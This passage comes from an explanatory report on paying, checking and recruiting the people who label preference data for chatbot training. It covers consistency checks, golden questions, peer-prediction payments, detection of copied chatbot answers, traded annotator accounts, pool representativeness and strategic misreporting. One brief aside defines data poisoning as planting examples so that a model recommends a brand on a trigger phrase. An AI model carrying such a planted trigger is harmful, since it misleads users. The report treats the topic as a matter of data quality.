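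If an annotator judges 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly inspection would thus cover several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company whose experts have time for this could have them do the annotation instead, but would then need a way to check the experts. The company also can't judge an annotator by how the trained model turns out, because the model learns from many annotators' work at once, often mixed with AI feedback.

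The same difficulty affects estimates of how much of the data is bad. Liu and colleagues cite studies that put noise at more than 20% in many preference datasets, but some of the labels counted as noise may be honest minority opinions.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose to compare annotators with themselves. In self-consistency monitoring, the company puts some pairs into an annotator's queue twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. Their model assumes that she judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The probability that her two answers match is

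½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the probability that a careful annotator contradicts herself. If δ is 0.1, someone who judges every pair carefully will match 95% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs 86%, and someone who always guesses 50%. With 100 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 92 matches, the fully careful annotator would fail about 6% of the time, and the one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would pass about 5% of the time.

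The method needs no expert and doesn't penalize annotators for minority tastes. Liu and colleagues calculated that it beats the best possible inspection by experts over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when most pairs are close calls. Their comparison assumes δ is the same for every pair, but people probably change their minds more often on close calls, which would reduce the advantage.

A larger weakness is that annotators can be consistent without being careful, so the model detects only random carelessness. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer would pass every time, and so would one who recognises a repeated pair and remembers her choice.

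A company can then base pay on the consistency score. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed sum if enough repeated pairs match. A linear contract increases pay in proportion to the share that match. Both leave the company somewhat worse off than if it could observe effort directly, because luck affects the score and annotators want compensation for that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear one, where n is the number of repeated pairs. No other type of contract reduces the loss faster than the linear one. Going from 100 to 400 repeated pairs cuts the loss by about three-quarters with a linear contract, but only by about 56% with a bonus.

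The bonus does worse because of its threshold. An annotator who is confident of passing gains nothing from more care, so she eases off until she expects to pass by only a small margin, and some annotators then miss the bonus through bad luck. This result depends on people being able to adjust their effort in small steps. Earlier work, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that bonuses do best when people choose between a few fixed levels of effort. Neither result shows how large the loss is in dollars.

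### Hidden questions with known answers

Golden questions are test items with known answers that a company hides among ordinary tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good golden question needs a clear answer and must look like the other tasks. A wrong choice on an unclear question isn't evidence of carelessness, and annotators who can spot the golden questions can concentrate on those and guess on everything else.

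The team used a reward model to find such questions in preference data. The further the model's predicted probability for a pair is from 50%, the better golden question the pair makes. In most of the six preference datasets the team tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%. The team suggests that experts then review the candidates, and that a company have dozens of questions or up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

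They then ran an experiment on Prolific with 90 annotators. Each annotator judged nine pairs of responses to questionable requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common type of attention check in surveys.

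| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Annotators who passed the golden questions got about 6.5 of the other seven pairs right on average, and those who failed got 5.7. Both checks identified more careful people, and golden questions seemed to do so slightly better. But with 45 annotators in each group, a gap of four points between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

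The experiment also used unusually easy material. The researchers chose pairs with fairly clear answers so that they could measure accuracy, and "which response is safer?" is closer to a factual question than "which do you prefer?". The results may not apply to work where careful people disagree. All the annotators knew there was a check and could earn the same bonus, so the experiment shows that golden questions can sort annotators, but not that they make anyone work harder.

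Choosing the questions with a reward model introduces a bias, because the annotators who pass are those who agree with the preferences of whoever trained the model. This bias matters little for questions about weapons smuggling but more for questions on which cultures differ.

### Paying for answers that fit other people's

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, without anyone needing to know the right answer. The simplest version pays annotators for agreeing with one another, but that can give them a reason to hide what they think. A reviewer paid this way who expects her colleagues to approve nearly every paper will approve a weak one too.

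Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that is meant to avoid this. It uses three annotators and three responses to the same prompt:

1. Rosa compares A and B.
2. Tom compares C and B, and Lena compares C and A. Nobody sees anyone else's choice.
3. Tom's and Lena's choices determine what Rosa's answer earns. She gets a bonus if they favour it and a penalty if they favour the opposite answer.

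| Tom prefers | Lena prefers | Rosa's payment for choosing A | Rosa's payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | +2 | −2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | C to A | −2 | +2 |

In the first row, Tom and Lena together rank A above C and C above B, which fits with A being better than B. In the last row, they rank the responses the other way round. We can't infer anything about A and B from the middle rows, so Rosa gets nothing.

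Suppose Rosa reads both responses and prefers A. Her preference is some evidence that B is weak and A is strong, so she might put the chance that Tom prefers C to B at 60% and the chance that Lena prefers C to A at 40%. Choosing A earns her an average of 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 units of payment. Choosing B would lose her 0.4 units on average, and flipping a coin would earn her nothing on average. If reading carefully costs Rosa $1, each unit must be worth at least $2.50 for reading to pay as well as guessing. At $2.50 a unit, her payment for the pair is +$5, $0 or −$5, and a base wage can cover the losses.

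Chen and colleagues prove that if everybody else reports honestly, Rosa does best by reporting honestly too. Honest reporting also pays more than any other situation in which everyone follows the same strategy, apart from everyone reversing their answers, which pays the same. The proof requires several assumptions:

- People's preferences must follow a common order. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority must prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition.
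- Annotators must be interchangeable, in that each one's opinion is a random draw from the same population.
- Before reading, annotators must have no reason to expect one response to be better. Telling them that A came from a newer model would break this condition.
- They must care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk, or who wants to influence what the model learns, may behave differently.

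Interchangeability is the hardest of these to defend for preference data. Suppose Rosa likes blunt answers and knows that most people don't. If she prefers A because it is blunt, she expects Lena to prefer C to A, and she can earn more by choosing B. The payment would then push the data towards majority taste. The payment also offers no protection if only some annotators agree on a strategy, because the proof only compares cases where all annotators use the same strategy.

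The company must also arrange for someone to make the two related comparisons. This can require up to six times as many comparisons, although the extra ones are usable as training data. Chen and colleagues tested the payment on existing data about people's sushi preferences. The data didn't fully satisfy their assumptions, but the payment still favored honest answers.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a simpler way to pay for rankings. Each annotator ranks several responses and is paid according to how many pairs she puts in the same order as another annotator chosen at random. If Rosa ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other annotator ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. The scheme allows for annotators who differ in reliability. Honest ranking gives Rosa at least as good a chance of reaching any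 given payment as dishonest ranking would, so she has no financial reason to rank dishonestly, even if she dislikes risk.

Paying for simple agreement works here because annotators have no usual answer to fall back on. Before anyone reads the responses, A is as likely to rank first as D. The scheme relies on the assumption that, whatever Rosa has noticed, a colleague is more likely to agree than disagree with her order for any pair. Her taste for blunt answers would violate this assumption too. The ranking payment doesn't replace the earlier one, because it requires at least two people to judge the same pair and the two schemes rest on incompatible mathematical assumptions.

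### Annotations written by AI

All of these checks work best against people who guess. They work less well against an annotator who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice. The chatbot may well give the same answer when a question is repeated, and golden questions are easy for it because they have clear answers. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their answers will also be correlated, and peer prediction may reward them for it.

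In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models when summarising documents. The estimate was an early warning, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one task on one platform soon after the release of ChatGPT.

Between March 2023 and April 2024, the data vendor Scale ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's models. According to internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained and Landymore summarises, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers were paid anyway, and that some whom Scale had removed came back by disguising their location. Trade in annotator accounts makes such returns easier. A former manager described receiving 800 spammers in a single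 batch. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text. Scale disputes the account and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. How much of the spam Google received or trained on is unknown.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed some written by AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. These figures measure how many researchers noticed the problem, not how much of the text was AI-written. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

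Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 cited an AI-like style and 28 cited suspiciously fast work. Only five had used automated detectors, which are unreliable. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste, but still received AI-written answers. 57% excluded these answers, but 14% kept them in the data without special treatment.

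These findings apply most directly to rubrics and example answers, which are also written text. They may understate the problem there, because a specialist at $400 an hour has more to gain from finishing early, or overstate it, because a vendor can afford to check expensive work closely. Preference pairs lack most of the signals that researchers rely on, since a click has no writing style to examine, though suspiciously fast clicks can still be detected. The harm is also different, because a developer that receives a chatbot's preferences instead of a person's has unknowingly paid the human price for AI feedback.

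*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect choices copied from a chatbot. The company first asks a chatbot the same questions and groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, it measures how often an annotator agrees with a colleague on the same question. It then subtracts how often her answer matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group.

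Suppose the chatbot picks A on a set of pairs. On half of them, 90% of people also pick A, and on the other half people split evenly. Two honest annotators will then agree on the same pair 66% of the time, but their answers to different pairs will match only 58% of the time. An honest annotator's score is the difference, 8 points. Someone who copies the chatbot always answers A, so she agrees with honest annotators 70% of the time, and an ordinary agreement check would rank her above them. But her score is zero, because her answers also match their answers to different pairs 70% of the time.

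The method has limits:

- It can catch people who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. Someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer is much harder to detect.
- Human answers must have more in common with one another than copied answers do, once the company has accounted for its own chatbot's choices. Zhang and colleagues found that this held in two datasets of subjective labels when cheaters and company used the same model, but a company may not know which model its annotators use.
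- The researchers simulated the cheaters. Their method was the most robust of those they compared on mixed groups, but real annotators may adapt once they learn how it works.

### Does higher pay buy better judgements?

In the moral hazard example, raising the base rate by $1 a pair gives careful and careless annotators the same raise, so it doesn't make care any more worthwhile. Only pay that depends on quality can do that, and its effect depends on how well quality is checked.

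Higher base pay could still improve the data in other ways, by attracting more skilled people and giving annotators more to lose. Suppose each week of careless work raises the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points. Careless work then has an expected cost of $10 a week for someone who would lose $500 by being dismissed, and $100 a week for someone who would lose $5,000. Both effects depend on the vendor being able to recognise good work. Job instability weakens the incentive to be careful, because annotators who expect the project to end next month have little to lose.

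In theory, higher pay without verification can also attract people who claim qualifications they don't have. Work in the Scale programme often called for advanced degrees, but former contractors said that nobody checked whether people had them. "People made so much money", one recalled. This is a single case, and Scale disputes it, but it fits the theory.

Respondents to the union's survey reported obstacles that higher pay alone wouldn't remove. Of these respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If an annotator has three minutes for a pair that takes five to read, a quality bonus may do little except penalise her for the time limit. These are workers' own accounts, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't measure the quality of the work.

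None of this evidence isolates the effect of the pay rate on preference data. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same pay, and the results on contracts and peer prediction are mathematical. A direct test would randomly assign annotators different rates for the same pairs, with the same checks and time limits, and compare their consistency and their accuracy on clear cases. Researchers would also have to vary the rate in the job advert to find out whether higher pay attracts better annotators. A vendor could run both tests during its ordinary work, but it would have little reason to publish results showing that its customers pay too much or its annotators earn too little.

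## Whose preferences the market collects

Even a large group of careful, honest annotators can mislead a developer if their preferences differ from those of the people the model will serve. Representativeness is how closely the judgements in a dataset match those of a stated population. The population has to be specified first, because the same dataset can represent Stack Overflow's voters well and Brazilian pensioners badly.

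Accuracy is different from representativeness, and it applies only where there is a right answer. If most people in a country believe that antibiotics cure colds, a representative pool of annotators will favour the chatbot answer that recommends them for a cold, and a single doctor would judge better. A panel can also be diverse without being representative. Ten people from each of ten regions don't represent a country where half the population lives in one region.

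Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They trace problems in annotated data to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotators. The remedies differ, since more checking catches mistaken clicks but doesn't broaden a pool in which everyone is under 35. They also warn that agreement doesn't make labels valid, because annotators can share a mistaken assumption. People with similar backgrounds probably agree more often, so the high agreement a vendor advertises may come partly from narrow recruitment.

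### Which population?

Users' preferences are the obvious ones to collect, because users are the people who use a chatbot's answers, and many of them pay for it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, a public preference dataset from Meta. They tried to match its participants to the people who use generative AI in each of five countries. But if 10% of users write 60% of the messages, a developer must still decide whether to give equal weight to each person or each message. Sampling only current users also leaves out anyone who stopped using the product, perhaps because it handled their language badly.

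Citizens have a claim to be consulted because chatbots affect even people who never use one, for example when their neighbours ask one about an election. A census also makes this population easy to describe. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used simplified census data to recruit its British and American samples. But most citizens have no view on which of two database queries is better.

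Specialists are often right about such questions. A pharmacist knows which dose is dangerous, but has no special authority on how blunt the answer should be or whether it should mention the patient's faith.

An answer may affect people who are neither users nor specialists. A landlord who asks a chatbot for a letter to a tenant may prefer the draft that frightens the tenant most. The tenant has more at stake but never sees the two drafts. People in the tenant's position matter most for judgements about harm, but they are the hardest to sample because nobody can list in advance everyone a chatbot's answers will affect.

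A developer can ask different groups about different questions: pharmacists about doses, users about length and layout, citizens about contested politics, and both tenants and landlords about rules on threatening letters. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested and which are factual, and at present the developer usually does.

### A pool that reverses the majority

Suppose two groups each make up half the population. In the first group, 70% prefer response A to response B, and in the second only 20% do. The vendor finds the first group easier to recruit, so that group makes up 90% of the paid pool.

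| | First group's share | Second group's share | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% |
| Paid pool | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% |

Most of the population prefers B, but most of the pool prefers A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is 0.62 higher than B's based on the pool's judgements, but would be 0.20 lower based on the population's. Training on the pool's judgements therefore pushes the chatbot towards the less popular response. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

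Reweighting corrects the average by giving each comparison a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the pool. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the first group and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the second. In training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by its weight. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the first group's 900 and the second group's 100 then each count as 500, and the weighted share preferring A is 45%.

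The price is precision, because half the result now rests on 100 comparisons. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as precise:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

By this rule, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5. It is larger still if the same people judge many pairs. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and at that rate the second group's 100 comparisons could come from two people.

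Reweighting also assumes that the second group's annotators are typical of their group. If the vendor reached only that group's university graduates, 40% of whom prefer A, the reweighted figure would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%, or 55%, and A would wrongly win again. The developer must also know which group each judge belongs to, so it can't reweight anonymous forum votes this way.

### How commerce selects the judges

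Platforms can license only the judgements that people make on them, which excludes those of people who get their advice from relatives, a priest or a private chat group. Among members, someone who votes 200 times a month has 200 times the influence of someone who votes once. The Stanford team warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and Western, but the most active voters may also differ from the rest of the membership. Restrictions that remove forums and news from open collections can further narrow the range of preferences available to developers without a licence.

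Pools of paid annotators can be small. Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators for the comparisons that Anthropic published from its early assistant. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned mostly from English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia.

The location of a vendor's workers also limits whom a buyer can reach. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific and found that its workers outside Britain and the United States were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America. To stop the most active countries from dominating, they set up 33 separate national studies with quotas. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

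Wages also affect who takes part. PRISM paid £9 an hour, which would attract few London accountants but compares well with ordinary pay in much of Africa. A single rate can therefore attract people from different parts of the income scale in different countries. Many vendors avoid this by paying local rates, but that gives buyers a reason to get judgements wherever they are cheapest. A developer may then train a chatbot for American customers on the preferences of people who live elsewhere and have learned to guess what Americans like.

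A language attracts investment when enough of its speakers will pay for the result. If guidelines, auditors and tests for a new language cost $100,000, the cost per paying user is 5 cents with two million users but $5 with 20,000. Existing datasets fit this pattern. Anthropic's published comparisons are entirely in English, and so are 99% of PRISM's. In Community Alignment, 66% of comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, which each have at least tens of millions of speakers.

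Small amounts of non-English data can make a difference. Ryan and colleagues examined Tülu, an open collection of example answers that its makers intended to be in English. About 13% of it was in other languages, mostly because it included chats that users had shared online. A model trained on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Bengali had only 71 examples in the collection, and the finished Tülu model did about 8% worse in Bengali than before training on a second test, which asks a model to find answers in a passage. A modest purchase of text in a neglected language may be worth far more than its share of the budget suggests.

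The turn to specialists changes the pool of annotators again. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied papers from the main language technology conferences. The share of annotation tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 47% in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025, while the share done by people with specialised knowledge rose from 19% to 37%. These are academic projects, but the recruitment of lawyers and physicists at high wages suggests a similar shift in the commercial market.

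Specialists improve accuracy, but they are also better educated and probably richer than most users. Rubrics magnify their influence. When a lawyer's rubric is used to grade 1,000 answers, her view of the correct filing deadline affects every grade, which is why she was hired. If the rubric also awards points for a formal tone, her taste in prose affects every grade too.

### Accounts for sale

Pay that depends on location gives people a reason to lie about where they are. AlgorithmWatch's investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for annotation platforms, especially Scale AI's Outlier. Outlier pays the customary rate in each country, so someone in Kenya or India can earn more through a Spanish account than through a local one. Traders offer such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Some account owners in Europe and North America also hire "taskers" abroad,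 who do the work for a share of the pay.

The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under the name Bartolome, with a Spanish phone number. A man with a Kenyan number offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He used a residential proxy, a service that made the internet connection appear to come from a home in Spain. He claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID.

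They then tried to buy a finished account. They paid $100, the seller demanded another $50, and they never received the account. In a second experiment, they advertised for taskers, offering 40% of an account's earnings, and spoke to six people from Kenya. One said he had worked on a Canadian account the week before and its owner gave him half. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

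Outlier didn't say directly whether it can be certain that the people who sign up do the work themselves. In a statement, it said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts promptly. A student in Germany who works for Outlier told reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

The investigation doesn't establish how common the practice is. Traders have an incentive to exaggerate, and at least one seems to have been a swindler. But even a modest amount of false labelling can distort a correction. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a fifth of the comparisons recorded under the first group really come from the second. The first group's apparent support for A falls from 70% to 60%, and the reweighted total falls from 45% to 40%. The developer believes it has balanced the two groups, but part of the weight meant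 for the first group has gone to the second.

The trade in accounts harms representativeness more than accuracy. If a mathematician in Nairobi solves a problem correctly through an Italian account, the solution is still correct. But if the task is to pick the answer that suits Italians, the developer pays Italian rates for the preference of someone in Nairobi. The pool of annotators may even be more diverse than the records suggest, but the developer can't use diversity it doesn't know about.

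### How often the judges are unknown

Many datasets come with no record of the judges. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model agreed with the final human labels 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

| Detail of the annotators | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
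|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Papers now report more about their annotators, but they used to report very little. The figure for education overstates how often papers report it, because the extraction rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. The sample may also make reporting look more common than it is, since the search terms favoured papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract. Some of the tasks, such as marking the names in a sentence, hardly depend on who does them, but papers on subjective matters such as hate speech and humour were not systematically better at reporting overall.

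Collecting such details also raises privacy concerns. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution against gathering sensitive information that a project doesn't need, and a worker may reasonably not want a vendor to record how she votes. A developer could ask for totals by group instead of individual profiles. Totals would show whether some groups are overrepresented in a pool, but the developer would need a group label on every comparison to reweight the data.

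### What changes when the judges change

PRISM offers the most direct evidence that model rankings depend on who rates the models. In late 2023, its participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many of them about their values or a controversial subject. In each conversation, they rated up to four opening responses on a sliding scale. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models again using only participants in Africa, Mistral 7B rose seven places. Llama 7B fell seven places when they used only participants in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four when they used only those in the United States.

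These models are now obsolete, and part of the movement in rankings was noise. Even random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the ten leading models was best. Participants also chose their own topics, so a regional ranking partly reflects what people there asked about.

Kirk and colleagues also used the same data to simulate a choice closer to the one a developer makes. They let a small panel choose one model for everyone, then checked how highly the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose poorly. In the American sample, panels of 100 men served the whole sample worse than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people served the whole sample well but left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that difference.

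Even a representative panel can only identify the model that suits the most people, and more than half of its members may still prefer a different one. In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, against up to three others.

Preference datasets also reward different qualities. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared PRISM with votes from a general chatbot arena, where visitors choose between two models' answers, and with MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert judgements. Politeness was an advantage in PRISM and MultiPref but apparently not in the arena, whose voters also gave little or no credit for ethical considerations. Such considerations were relevant to 48% of comparisons in PRISM and 19% in the arena. This gap suggests that the results could reflect differences in what people asked as well as in who judged the answers,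 since a coding question, for example, offers little chance to reward moral reflection.

Studies of finished models go back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared nine models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in the United States. Ryan and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured models before and after alignment training. Before alignment training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion on their measure of similarity. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The model's answers were already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps between the United States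 and both Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

The study can't show that American annotators caused this shift. Three of its four chat models learned from preferences that GPT-4 supplied. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human judgements that Meta hasn't published.

The same study found that a bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the chatbot. The reward model for Starling, one of the four, ranked foreign countries much as Americans did in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 depending on the year. The chatbot trained with it did not rank countries that way. Ryan and colleagues suggest that training probably included no questions about countries, so the reward model's ranking had no effect on the chatbot. Whose preferences a model learns therefore depends on the prompts as well as on who judges the responses.

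### When every response is alike

The responses people choose from matter just as much. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with procrastination, and chose among four short responses. Most response sets varied along one of two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other goes from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

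People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. Nearly all the answers in English fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

This is a problem for preference data because annotators usually choose among responses that such models wrote. A grieving annotator may want a reply that draws on her faith. If all four responses are secular, she picks the kindest, and her choice is recorded as a preference for kind secular replies. A developer could hire a representative pool of annotators and still never learn what she wanted. On average, four responses sampled from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

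The remedy takes little effort. When the team told a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The team also tried to train models towards each end of the two scales. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on the varied responses won roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the responses and judged the fine-tuned models, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data, but not whether people would like the result.

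The survey also raises doubts about quotas by country. Opinions differed greatly within each of the five countries, but the overall pattern looked similar in all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the countries looked similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. For prompts like a request for help with procrastination, recruiting both religious and secular Americans may matter more than adding a sixth country, though questions about abortion or immigration could well be different.

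### Can a developer buy a balanced pool?

If developers want representative judgements, vendors can recruit to a quota, which is good value in simple cases. To match the precision of 1,000 balanced comparisons, a developer could buy 2,778 from the lopsided pool described earlier, 2,500 of them from the first group, and reweight them. Alternatively, it could set a quota and buy 500 from each group. If the first group's comparisons cost $1 each, the quota is cheaper as long as the second group's cost less than $9 each.

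Participants' wages needn't be the main expense of collecting preferences. PRISM's 1,500 participants worked for 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 at £9 an hour. But Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States, so a buyer who wants one for Nigeria may first have to pay someone to build a pool of participants.

Meta's well-funded attempt to recruit annotators to match demographic targets fell short. Zhang and colleagues gave their vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and the vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The first wave missed the targets, so the researchers commissioned a second aimed at the missing groups. Even then, 69% of the Indian annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

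The team selected 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators to form a subset roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, setting aside 39% of the people they had paid. They gave up on balancing education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative. More than three-quarters of its American members had completed a post-secondary qualification. The team did not balance the subset by politics either, and 34% of the Americans called themselves left-leaning, while 15% called themselves right-leaning.

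Some of the imbalance came from quality control. Annotators had to explain many of their choices in English so that auditors could check their work, which made it harder to recruit people with less schooling in Brazil or Italy. The vendor could have hired auditors for each language, but that would have cost more. Checks that make judgements more careful can also make them less representative, and a buyer who looks only at pass rates won't notice the change.

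The YouGov survey's participants, by contrast, matched each country's population on education and region. They answered 20 multiple-choice questions each, which is much less work than training for a job and holding long conversations with a chatbot. The 15,000 participants made about 300,000 choices, more than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. But all of these choices concerned the same 60 prompts, none of which the participants had written.

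Short surveys can test a large annotation pool, though they can't replace one. A developer could show a few dozen of the pool's response pairs to a representative sample of the public and compare the results. If 65% of the pool but only 45% of the public prefer the same response, the developer knows it has a problem before it trains anything. It may not pay for the test, however, because the people a pool misses are often those who spend the least on chatbots.

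## Strategic misreporting by people who care what the model learns

Quotas and weights correct for who gives the judgements, but not for whether the judgements are sincere. An annotator who cares how a chatbot will behave may misreport strategically, stating a preference she doesn't hold in order to move the trained model towards what she wants. Unlike a careless annotator's errors, which usually fall in no particular direction, her false answers all push the same way, so they don't cancel out as the dataset grows. She also passes most checks for carelessness, because she can repeat her answers and get the golden questions right.

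A strategic annotator distorts the developer's measurement of preferences, whereas a poisoner plants corrupted examples to teach the model a specific behaviour, such as recommending one brand whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

The ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool suggest that some people will give up money to influence a model. But the participants may have been teaching values they sincerely held, and that can be hard to distinguish from misreporting.

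### Three borderline cases

Suppose an annotator has a sincere political view and wants the chatbot to share it. A single preference pair records only the winner, so she can exaggerate her preference only across many pairs. Judging honestly, she would choose the response that leans her way 70% of the time, because the other one is sometimes better written. If she chooses it 95% of the time, the gap in reward under the Bradley–Terry formula rises from 0.85 to 2.94. This is strategic misreporting, even though her view is sincere. Another annotator might honestly prefer such responses 95% of the time, and the developer couldn't tell the two apart from their choices.

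A company that has its staff pose as customers and praise its product on a forum is harder to classify. The staff may like the product, but they hide that they work for the company. If the company only wants a chatbot to find the post in a web search, no training is involved. If it collects upvotes so that a reward model will favour such praise, it is misreporting strategically. If it wants a model to name the product whenever someone asks about a topic such as sleep, the practice is close to poisoning.

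A developer might also recruit people to vote for its model in a public ranking. The votes are false if the recruits choose its responses regardless of quality, but the developer is trying to raise its rank, not change what any model learns. The votes affect alignment only if someone later trains on them. Asking loyal customers to vote honestly is not misreporting, though it makes the voters less representative.

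### Averages and medians

Five annotators each choose how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. If the annotator who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to her preference. Without the scale's upper limit of 10, she could report 23 and raise the average to exactly 8.

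The median, the middle answer when all five are sorted, is also 5, and it stays at 5 when she reports 10. She could change it only by reporting a number below 5, which would move the result away from her ideal. The same reasoning applies to the other four if each prefers settings closer to their own ideal. Nobody gains by lying, so the median is strategyproof here. Even if the last two annotators both report 10, the median doesn't move.

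A strategyproof rule still depends on the developer knowing how many people are reporting, because one person can shift the result by using extra accounts. If the last annotator opens two more accounts and reports 10 from each, the seven answers are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 6.

### How one annotator can manipulate RLHF

A chatbot has many such settings, and annotators compare responses instead of stating a number. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case. In its model, each annotator judges a fixed set of response pairs. How much she likes a response is a weighted sum of its features, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic annotator answers as if she had different weights, because she cares how the finished chatbot behaves. The developer wants the behaviour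 that benefits annotators most on average.

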